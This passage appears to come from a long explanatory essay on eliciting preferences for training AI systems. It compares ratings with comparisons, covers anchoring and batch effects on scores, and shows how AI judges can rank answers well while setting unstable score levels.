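The pattern is consistent with payments directing training towards the differences that labelers care about. Comparison-only training did better on style, which Whitfill and Slocum consider wasted effort. But the results come without error bars, and on all pairs both models did about as well as chance. The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a tenth of the penalty, training with payments scored 65% on all pairs and comparison-only training scored 50%. With two and a half times the penalty, both scored 34%. Arena-Hard counts every win equally, so a higher win rate there doesn't show that the model makes better trade-offs. In another check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference from 1 to 10, and the ratings served as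 weights. Training with payments scored 49% to comparison-only training's 46%, but this weighting treats a 10 as ten times as important as a 1.

### Comparisons that cross prompts

The subtitle of *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*, is stronger than the theorem justifies. The labelers in the first experiment also said which of two whole policies was better. The theorem doesn't apply to these comparisons, which use no numbers, because each involves several prompts at once. A developer who prefers model A to model B shows that the gap between the burn answers is larger than the gap between the tax answers. Suppes drew the same inference from swaps of household appliances.

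Gambles that involve more than one prompt can reveal the exact ratio. Suppose a labeler can either improve the tax answer for certain or improve the burn answer with probability *p*. If the labeler is indifferent when *p* is 1%, the improvement to the burn answer is worth a hundred times as much. Whitfill and Slocum mention lotteries as future work. They estimate that choosing between two complete chatbots might take a labeler weeks, but a question about two prompts is no harder to answer than a request for a price.

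Comparing answers to different prompts wouldn't show how much each answer could improve, and the trade-off depends on that. Such comparisons would put all the answers in one order, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. But saying that the answer about burns is better than the answer about tax only compares their levels of quality.

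### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Labelers often grade how strongly they prefer one response to another, and these grades might supply the information about strength that a bare comparison lacks. For Llama 3, Meta's labelers chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), Meta then treated the top two grades as the same and discarded the comparisons with the other two. The paper proposes a way to use all the grades.

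Some training methods give each grade of preference a numeric label between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if the first answer is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better, and 0.5 if the two are tied. These methods then train the reward model so that its predicted win rate for the first answer is as close as possible to the label. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 moves the difference between the two answers' reward scores towards ln 3, or about 1.1.

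The 0.75 is justified by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. For instance, if 80% of people prefer it, labelers who can only answer "better" or "tied" should say "better" 60% of the time and "tied" 40%, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. To make the assumption more realistic, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer.

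With that instruction, the grades measure the same thing as repeated votes. A labeler who follows it can't call the removal of an obvious typo "slightly better", because nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version. The typo and the medical error both get the top grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, graded and ungraded labels have the same expected training error for every possible reward model, so with unlimited data the grades wouldn't change which reward model is best. But each graded label contains less noise, so the developer needs fewer of them.

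That advantage can be substantial. Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small reward models on labels with different numbers of grades and tested them on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from outside the training data. For one model, accuracy rose from 76.7% with ungraded labels to 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. For the other, it rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with either three or five grades. But the labels came from a larger reward model, not people, and were generated so that the assumption held. The experiment therefore shows how much grades help if the assumption is true.

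Labelers without the special instruction will probably use "slightly better" in its ordinary sense, to mean a small improvement, regardless of how many people would agree with it. The grade then contains information about strength that votes lack, and it would separate the typo from the medical error. But 0.75 is no longer the right number for "slightly better". The developer has to find out how many slight improvements are worth one large one, and whether the answer is the same for burns as for tax.

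## Why do people's ratings and rankings of the same things disagree?

A developer who has ratings can always turn them into comparisons. If one answer got a 5 and another got a 4, the first one wins. This discards the size of the gap, and even the winner is often not the answer a labeler would pick when comparing the two directly.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test of whether ratings and rankings agree, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated single answers from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Others compared pairs of answers by the same criteria and could call a pair equal. GPT-3.5 did both tasks too. Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs for the human workers, and on 58% of about 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5.

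### Ties and reversals

| | Human workers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from both methods | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie under one method. These aren't necessarily contradictions, since two answers can both deserve a 5 while one is still slightly better. The two methods produced opposite winners for 14.2% of the human pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Even so, the agreement is low. The two sets of human verdicts would have matched on about 33% of pairs by chance, given how often each method produced each verdict.

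The human ratings and comparisons also came from different people, thirteen workers for each, so the 59.4% disagreement reflects a change of judges as well as a change of method. To separate the two effects roughly, we can use a check by Bansal and colleagues of how often one worker's comparison agreed with the majority of three others. Giving half credit when only one side called a tie, they found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. On this measure, changing both the method and the judges lowered agreement no more than changing the judges alone. The method may still have had some effect, though, because both sides of the 63.1% figure pool three workers' judgments, which should make them less noisy than one worker's.

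People also change their answers when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared the same two answers in two sessions and favored the same one both times in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". In Bansal and colleagues' study, the two methods produced the same winner in 66% of the cases where both produced one. The tasks were different, but this disagreement rate of about a third is close to what repeating a single method can produce.

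GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the comparisons, so a change of judges can't explain why they disagree. But its ties arose differently in the two formats. It rated most answers a 5 or a 6, which produced many equal ratings. In the comparisons it always had to pick a winner, and Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its pick changed after they swapped the order of the answers. Its pick changed for 47.1% of pairs.

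Disagreement is also more common when answers are close in quality. Among the pairs judged by humans that had a winner under both methods, the average gap in ratings was 1.58 points when the methods agreed and 1.28 when they didn't. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), many of the comparisons were between items far apart in quality, and the majority choice of eight participants always matched the order of the existing ratings.

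### Each method favors its own model

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and human workers judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When the workers compared answers, Alpaca-7B without a reward model won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained model raised this to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When workers rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained model.

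The reversal under human ratings is only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. The pattern was clearer with a different reward model, RoBERTa-Large, and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The ratings-trained version won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 rated the responses but lost 43.9% to 47.3% when it compared them. Bansal and colleagues also converted the ratings to comparisons and trained on them with the same formula as the real comparisons. Each evaluation method still favored the version whose data was collected the same way, so the difference in training formulas doesn't explain the pattern. A developer who trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate the improvement that people would see with the other method.

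### When the same people do both

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the same annotators gave both kinds of judgment. Each saw a prompt with two answers, rated both on five-point scales, and then said which was better and by how much. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The agreement is far better than in Bansal and colleagues' data, but the annotators saw both answers when they rated them, and had just given those ratings when they stated a preference. Wang and colleagues also averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair, which removes outliers and raises the correlation.

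When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that comparisons derived from ratings were "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley–Terry reward models, but they give no figures. They suggest that annotators have different expectations when rating an answer than when choosing between two.

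The ratings are still useful. A reward model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings directly scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.7% for the best model trained from scratch on comparisons. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons gave 93.7%. So the conversion seems to have lost information in the ratings, and each kind of data added something to the other.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 specialists in Chinese painting rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, then compare pairs of the same paintings after a two-day rest. Agreement between experts, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.697 for rankings derived from ratings and 0.795 for rankings derived from comparisons. The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. The larger number of judgments was only part of the reason for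 the higher agreement. When Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences between the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 28.7% of the pairs, compared with 42.4% when the experts compared the paintings directly.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, found a larger difference with AI-written legal documents. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers either scored each document against a checklist or compared documents in pairs, using one method per task. The lawyers preferred the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but it scored higher on the checklist 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. After pooling the lawyers' judgments for each task, the correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklists. The gap looks larger in the correlations than in the percentages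 because, with only three levels, a single swap of neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

The better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker documents to reverse the difference in length, had lawyers compare 300 matched pairs, and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but lawyers may also use it as a shortcut for judging quality. A checklist with points for particular items also differs from a single overall score. Documents at different levels got the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria.

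People may also judge a whole differently from its parts. Participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) gave practically equal ratings to an AI's and a human's comments on individual sentences. When asked which set of comments they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's.

### Four at a time

Comparing every pair is slow. Best–worst scaling reduces the work by showing a person several items at once, usually four, and asking for the best and the worst. For items A, B, C and D, choosing A as best and D as worst settles five of the six pairs, leaving B against C. The simplest score for an item is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

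In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) used best–worst scaling and a nine-point rating scale to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. They collected the same total number of judgments with each method. They repeatedly split each method's judgments into two halves, calculated scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was about 0.98 for best–worst scaling and about 0.95 for ratings.

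Both figures are high because much of the random error cancels out when each item gets many judgments. The result shows that best–worst scaling gives a more repeatable order for the same effort, but not that the steps between the scores are equal. An item's score depends on the other items in its groups, and once an item is always picked as best, its score can't rise however much it improves.

### One option or two

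Noise can't explain disagreements that go consistently in one direction. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many cases in which people prefer one option when they see both together and the other when they see each alone.

In one experiment, participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbor $800, and the other gave each side $500. When participants saw both, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the second a higher rating. In another experiment, participants said what salary they would offer a programmer who knew a special computer language. Candidate J had written 70 programs in the language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while candidate S had written 10 and had an average of 4.9.

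| | Candidate J | Candidate S |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Seen separately | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Participants answered in dollars both times, so a change from numbers to choices can't have caused the reversal. Hsee and colleagues say it depends on how easily people can judge each attribute alone. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent average, but few know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see it next to 10.

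Judging things one at a time can lead people to value a larger set less than a smaller one. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinnerware set judged 24 intact pieces more favorably than the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

An AI answer can fail in the same way. Someone who sees only a fluent answer about burns may give it a 5 without noticing that it doesn't say when to see a doctor. The omission is easy to see next to an answer that includes the advice. But comparison can also mislead raters by drawing attention to a difference in length that no user would notice when reading one answer.

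In one example from Bansal and colleagues' data, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules, and neither answer followed them all. People who rated one answer at a time checked it against the rules, and gave the first answer 4, 4 and 5 and the second 2, 1 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate both answers when shown them together. These ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, although both used the same seven-point scale. This fits Hsee and colleagues' explanation, but without knowing how often separate ratings disagree when repeated, we can't tell how much of the 58% is noise.

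### Choices and prices

The form of the response can matter too. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. When students had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. When they had chosen the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices contradicted their choices, so they weren't just indifferent.

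According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, people set a price on a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually too little. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chances of winning. The reversals were less frequent but still occurred when 14 students played for real money after careful individual instruction. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports them again among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

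These experiments compared choices with prices, so they don't show that a score from 1 to 7 would reverse a choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work suggested that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the chances of winning. The experiments give more reason to worry about asking labelers how much they would pay for a better answer, as Whitfill and Slocum did, because a question about money may give extra weight to aspects of the answer that are easily expressed in money.

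Choices have weaknesses too. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences...* finds that the other options on offer affect people's choices more than the prices they name. The proposed reason is that naming a price makes people think of outside standards, such as shop prices for similar goods. Similarly, a rater who applies a fixed standard to each answer could be less affected by the other answers on the screen than someone who only compares them.

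### Irrelevant numbers

The number from which a person starts a rating may have nothing to do with the item. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

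Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested whether an anchor also changes what people will pay. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, and to say whether they would buy each of six products at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might have to buy it. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

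Yet the students' valuations followed a consistent order. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine above an average one. The title refers to this combination of arbitrary levels and coherent relative valuations. The gaps between valuations were also arbitrary. On average, students in the bottom fifth offered about $7 more for the keyboard than for the trackball, while those in the top fifth offered about $29 more. The two groups' rankings were similar, but someone using the dollar amounts would have concluded that the top fifth saw the keyboard as a much larger improvement over the trackball.

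Later studies support anchoring of estimates more firmly than anchoring of values. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study. But their anchors contained real information, so it was reasonable to start from them. For example, one group learned that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York, and another that it is less than 6,000 miles away.

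Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated Ariely and colleagues' procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak anchoring effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked people to value a bottle of wine after showing them an obviously random price, and the anchor had no detectable effect in a large sample. So we can't assume that any arbitrary number will triple a valuation. For AI ratings, the more plausible anchors are informative ones, such as an earlier score for the same answer or the example scores in the instructions, and these may affect AI judges too.

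### The same answer in two batches

The other items in a batch can move a rating even if nobody mentions a number. The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for this in 1965, which he called range-frequency theory. On a scale from 1 to 5, it says

rating = 1 + 4 × [*wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*].

*R* is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst item in the batch to 1 for the best. *F* is the share of the other items that are worse. The weight *w* is often close to one half, so people compromise between dividing the range evenly and using every score equally often.

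Suppose a rater sees a batch of 11 answers with qualities from 0 to 100, and one of them has a quality of 50. In a mostly weak batch, eight of the other ten answers are worse. In a mostly strong batch, only two are. *R* is 0.5 in both batches, so with *w* at one half the ratings are

- mostly weak batch: 1 + 4 × (0.25 + 0.40) = 3.6
- mostly strong batch: 1 + 4 × (0.25 + 0.10) = 2.4.

The same answer is rated 1.2 points lower because of the other answers in its batch. If the strong batch also had no answer below 40, *R* would fall to 10/60 and the rating to about 1.7.

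Suppose the weak batch also contains an answer of quality 40, which is better than seven of the others. Its rating is 1 + 4 × (0.20 + 0.35) = 3.2. That is higher than the 2.4 the better answer gets in the strong batch, so converting the ratings to a comparison gives the wrong winner, a mistake a person who saw the two answers together would not make.

Within one batch, the formula always keeps answers in the right order, because *R* and *F* both rise with quality, but equal differences in quality can produce unequal differences in rating. In the weak batch, going from 40 to 50 adds 0.4 points. In the strong batch, if three other answers fall between one of quality 80 and one of quality 90, going from 80 to 90 raises *R* by 0.1 and *F* by 0.4, which adds a full point. The scale stretches where answers are crowded together, which helps the rater tell them apart but doesn't measure how much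 the difference matters.

Parducci found similar effects in moral judgments. In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), he describes students who rated how wrong various acts were. The students judged the same acts more leniently when the other acts on the list were worse.

### A different feeling or a different number?

A student who calls a misdeed less serious after reading a list of worse ones may disapprove of it less, or may disapprove just as much but be saving the top of the scale for the worst acts. People often use words for size in this second way, as when someone calls a mouse large and an elephant small without thinking that the mouse is bigger.

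Frederick and Mochon (2012) argue for the second explanation in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring*. They found that exposure to a number on a scale changed how people used that scale but didn't change their related judgments on other scales. If the item itself had seemed larger or smaller, those judgments should have changed too. The effect occurred even with objective units such as pounds, so replacing points with a physical or monetary unit doesn't guarantee a stable scale.

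Reversals between joint and separate evaluation are harder to explain this way. A person who sees candidate S's 10 programs learns that candidate J's 70 is a lot, which is a good reason to think better of J. When labelers notice that an answer lacks a warning only because another answer includes it, their opinion of the first answer changes, not just the number they choose for it.

Some ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They chose this case from pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points, so it isn't typical, but it is hard to believe that the person's feelings about a routine greeting changed that much. When people in another dataset rated how harmful requests were, 16.7% of their ratings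 differed by more than 30 points between requests with the same meaning but different wording. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such differences as signs that people construct judgments on the spot from whatever stands out.

A researcher could test whether the batch changes how much people value an answer by having two groups rate the same answer, one among weak answers and the other among strong ones, and then asking both groups to compare it with a new answer. If the ratings differ but the comparisons don't, the batch has changed only how people use the numbers, and the developer can correct for that. If the comparisons also differ, the batch has changed what people prefer, and switching from ratings to rankings won't solve the problem.

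### Labels and reference examples

Labels such as "good" and "excellent" don't help much if people interpret them relative to the other answers in the batch. A label like "contains a mistake that could injure the user" is better because whether it applies to an answer doesn't depend on the others.

Telling raters about the range also helps. Hsee and colleagues predict that people who know only a test's average score will sort scores into good and bad, with little distinction within each group, while people who know the best and worst possible scores will distinguish more finely. In Parducci's formula, showing every rater the same very bad and very good answers fixes *R* but not *F*, because raters may still spread their scores evenly over whatever batch they get. Even with the range fixed at 0 to 100, the answer of quality 50 gets 3.6 in one batch and 2.4 in the other.

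Zhao and colleagues gave their experts reference paintings for each score on each quality, and kept them available during the rating. The experts reached the agreement of 0.697 with this help. Each expert's average score still fell anywhere from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. These differences are also a problem for anyone who adds up different people's ratings.

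They then combined the two kinds of judgment. They used comparisons to order the paintings, and placed that order on the 1-to-5 scale using a few reference paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two formulas for turning comparisons into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without the reference paintings. Some of this improvement was inevitable, since both formulas pulled the same paintings towards the same scores.

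Raters can use reference examples more directly by deciding which two examples a new answer falls between. Each rating then becomes a few comparisons with answers that stay the same from batch to batch. This should weaken the influence of the other answers in the batch, and it gives each score a fixed meaning. But the sizes of the steps between scores now depend on whoever chose the examples. If the example for 2 recommends butter for a burn, the example for 3 gives the right treatment, and the example for 4 only adds a friendlier tone, the step from 2 to 3 will be worth far more than the step from 3 to 4, even when every rater applies the scale perfectly.

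## Do scores given by AI judges have a stable scale?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on "overall misaligned behavior" and better than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison comes from an automated behavioral audit, which works like a larger version of Petri, with an AI judge scoring simulated conversations (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). For a model that Anthropic tested in April 2026, the audit included 2,300 conversations and about 30 scored dimensions, according to the online summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. Anthropic also tested that model with Petri itself, using judge models from three companies to score each transcript. The published figures are averages over all transcripts and all three judges, according to another summary, *Petri*.

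Anthropic itself calls turning a model's behavior into numbers "inherently reductive." Averaging the scores assumes that the steps between them are equal and that a 3 means the same thing to all three judges, whether the conversation is about tax or sabotage. With AI judges, it also assumes that a score depends on the behavior in the transcript and not on incidental features of the judge's instructions.

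### The right order at the wrong level

Developers commonly choose a judge by checking whether it ranks answers as people do. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) tested whether such a judge also gives the same scores as people. They used a survey in which US workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. On the survey's nine-point scale, 1 means someone would have to redo the work completely, 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits, and 9 means it is superior. A score of 7 or more counts as acceptable.

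Lyu and Thompson compared the workers' ratings of 4,501 answers with scores from 33 AI judge configurations. The configurations used models from six families and differed in the model, the instructions, the examples in the prompt, and whether the judge saw one answer or several at a time. Many configurations share a model, so they aren't 33 independent tests.

They tested whether judges ordered answers as workers did, using pairs of answers to the same task that had different worker scores. A judge got 1 for the same order, 0 for the reverse and 0.5 for a tie, so guessing would average 0.5. The median configuration averaged 0.631 and the best 0.658. All 33 beat chance, but a simple statistical model that used only the words in each answer, trained on 36,649 other worker ratings, averaged 0.643.

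The levels of the scores varied much more. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Judge | Pair accuracy | Mean score minus workers' mean | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, one answer at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, several answers at a time | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
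| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Workers | | 0 | 61.1% |

The judges in the first two rows rank answers equally well, yet their average scores are 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale. Across all 33 configurations, the share of answers rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, with the highest share coming from a judge that gave almost every answer an 8. Estimates of which jobs AI can do would therefore vary widely with the judge used. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 68.7% of the 307 occupations, while Opus 4.7 accepted most of them in 0.3%.

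### Why the order doesn't fix the averages

Even a judge that ordered every task's answers perfectly could produce any averages at all. Let *x*<sub>*ti*</sub> be the score of answer *i* to task *t*, and let *x̄*<sub>*t*</sub> be the average for that task. Choose any new average *m*<sub>*t*</sub> for each task and any positive number *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, and recode the scores as

*x*′<sub>*ti*</sub> = *a*<sub>*t*</sub>*x*<sub>*ti*</sub> + *b*<sub>*t*</sub>, where *b*<sub>*t*</sub> = *m*<sub>*t*</sub> − *a*<sub>*t*</sub>*x̄*<sub>*t*</sub>.

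The order within each task stays the same because *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is positive. But the task's average is now *a*<sub>*t*</sub>*x̄*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*<sub>*t*</sub>, which equals *m*<sub>*t*</sub>. Occupation averages are weighted averages of the task averages, so they can change just as freely. A nine-point scale limits the possible recodings but still allows many, as in this example.

| Task | Workers' scores | Mean | Judge's scores | Mean |
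|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Tax | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

The judge agrees with the workers about every pair of answers to the same task. But the workers think the tax answers are better on average, while the judge accepts every answer about burns and none about tax. In the real data, Lyu and Thompson found over 7,000 pairs of tasks in which a judge kept the order of answers within both tasks while the tasks' average scores moved in opposite directions by at least 0.6 points.

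If two assistants answer the same tasks and the judge is equally strict with both, *b*<sub>*t*</sub> adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out of the difference. This is why Whitfill and Slocum's theorem allowed a separate constant for each prompt. The stretch *a*<sub>*t*</sub> doesn't cancel, so tasks on which the judge spreads its scores widely count for more. A claim about one assistant, such as "people could use 61% of its answers unedited", depends on both *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and *b*<sub>*t*</sub>. The comparison between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 therefore depends less on how strict the judge is than either model's score does.

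### A small average error and a large acceptance error

GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points above the workers' average, closer to it than any other judge's. Yet it accepted 78.4% of the answers, 17.3 percentage points more than the workers did. Its scores were less spread out than theirs, and many fell at or just above the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 7. Workers score five answers 4, 6, 7, 9 and 9, and a judge scores them 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. Both averages are 7, because the judge scores the two worst answers too high and the two best too low by the same total. But the workers accept three answers and the judge accepts four, because it raised the 6 to a 7.

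So a developer who wants a judge to estimate an acceptance rate has to check how accurately it estimates that rate. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Choosing the judge with the best pair accuracy led to an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the share of acceptable answers. Choosing the judge that estimated this share most accurately led to an error of 5.8 points. Choosing the judge with the smallest average error always selected GPT-OSS-120B, which had an error of 17.3 points.

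A judge can get better at ordering the answers within a task while its average scores for tasks agree less with people's. When the fine-tuned Qwen model saw all the answers to a task together, with a scored example from another task, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658, but the correlation between its task averages and the workers' fell from 0.215 to 0.096. Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern in a separate set of answers, using criteria they had fixed in advance. The new instructions were to rate the answers relative to one another, and the judge's scores became close to a ranking. An answer's rank within its task explained 90% of the variation within tasks, and only 18% of the total variation was between tasks. Parducci's formula describes a similar effect in people, whose ratings depend partly on the rest of the batch. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and in tests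 with the original Qwen model the effects on averages were small and inconsistent.

### Correcting the scores

With enough human ratings, a developer can fit a curve that converts a judge's scores into the scores people would give. This reduced the average error of the 32 judges with nearly complete data to 0.003 points or less. But estimating the acceptance rate from the share of corrected scores that were 7 or higher still gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points. Each corrected score predicts the average human rating for similar answers. These predictions vary less than individual ratings, so too few of them reach 7.

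Directly predicting the probability of acceptance reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. Predicting the acceptance rate from the other workers' ratings, without using the judge, did too, so an accurate total doesn't show that the judge can tell which answers are acceptable. The corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings.

That low figure is partly due to the data. Each answer has only one worker rating, so when a judge and a worker disagree, we can't tell which was wrong. Random mistakes by workers would lower the pair accuracy and the 8.5%, but they wouldn't make a judge's average three points too low. The strict judges may be right, since the workers reported their own experience and may have missed errors. But the judges can't all be right, because some accept nearly everything and others almost nothing.

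Developers can calculate a reliability statistic from an AI judge's verdicts without human ratings, but it mostly describes the answers being judged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check science answers against ten-item checklists and calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how well the items on a test agree. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A developer who wants to know about the judge needs correct labels or has to vary the judge's prompt.

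### Changing only the numbers

If a judge's scores are on an interval scale, an answer that scores 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 should score 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and about 1.33 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5-mini score the same answers by the same criteria on 13 ranges, then converting all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. On the other 12 ranges, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score the same answer got on the range from 0 to 5, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

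Some of these changes would probably occur even if the judge scored an answer twice on the same range. Rounding could also contribute, because a judge that uses only whole numbers from 0 to 5 can't give an answer the equivalent of 90 out of 100. But the range also changed the average scores. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the average was 97.4 with a range of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 10, and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48.

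Some odd ranges caused far larger shifts. Compared with the range from 0 to 100, 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the range from 3.7 to 4.7, and 81.5% did on the range from 6.2 to 7.2. Only 16.0% did on the range from 6 to 7, which has the same width. The results differ because the judge gives certain numbers more often. Its most common score between 6.2 and 7.2 was 7.0, which converts to 80 on the range from 0 to 100. On the range from 0 to 5, it was 5, which converts to 100. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused few large shifts because the judge often gave a 2.0, which is close to the top.

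Audits are unlikely to use a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, but the result is evidence against the idea that the judge first estimates how good an answer is and then converts that estimate to the scale in the prompt. If it did, the step from a very good answer to an excellent one wouldn't depend on where the round numbers fall.

Clear scoring instructions help most when there is a right answer. Kim and colleagues compared a judge's scores on a 6.2-to-7.2 range with its scores on a 0-to-5 range. On a set of math problems, telling the judge to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, where the judge has to assess helpfulness and general quality, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Judging whether an assistant flatters its users is more like assessing helpfulness than grading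 math.

More capable judges mostly gave more stable scores. When the scoring range changed from 0 to 5 to 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen3 family, though, the smallest of the three models gave the most stable scores.

### Showing the judge an earlier score

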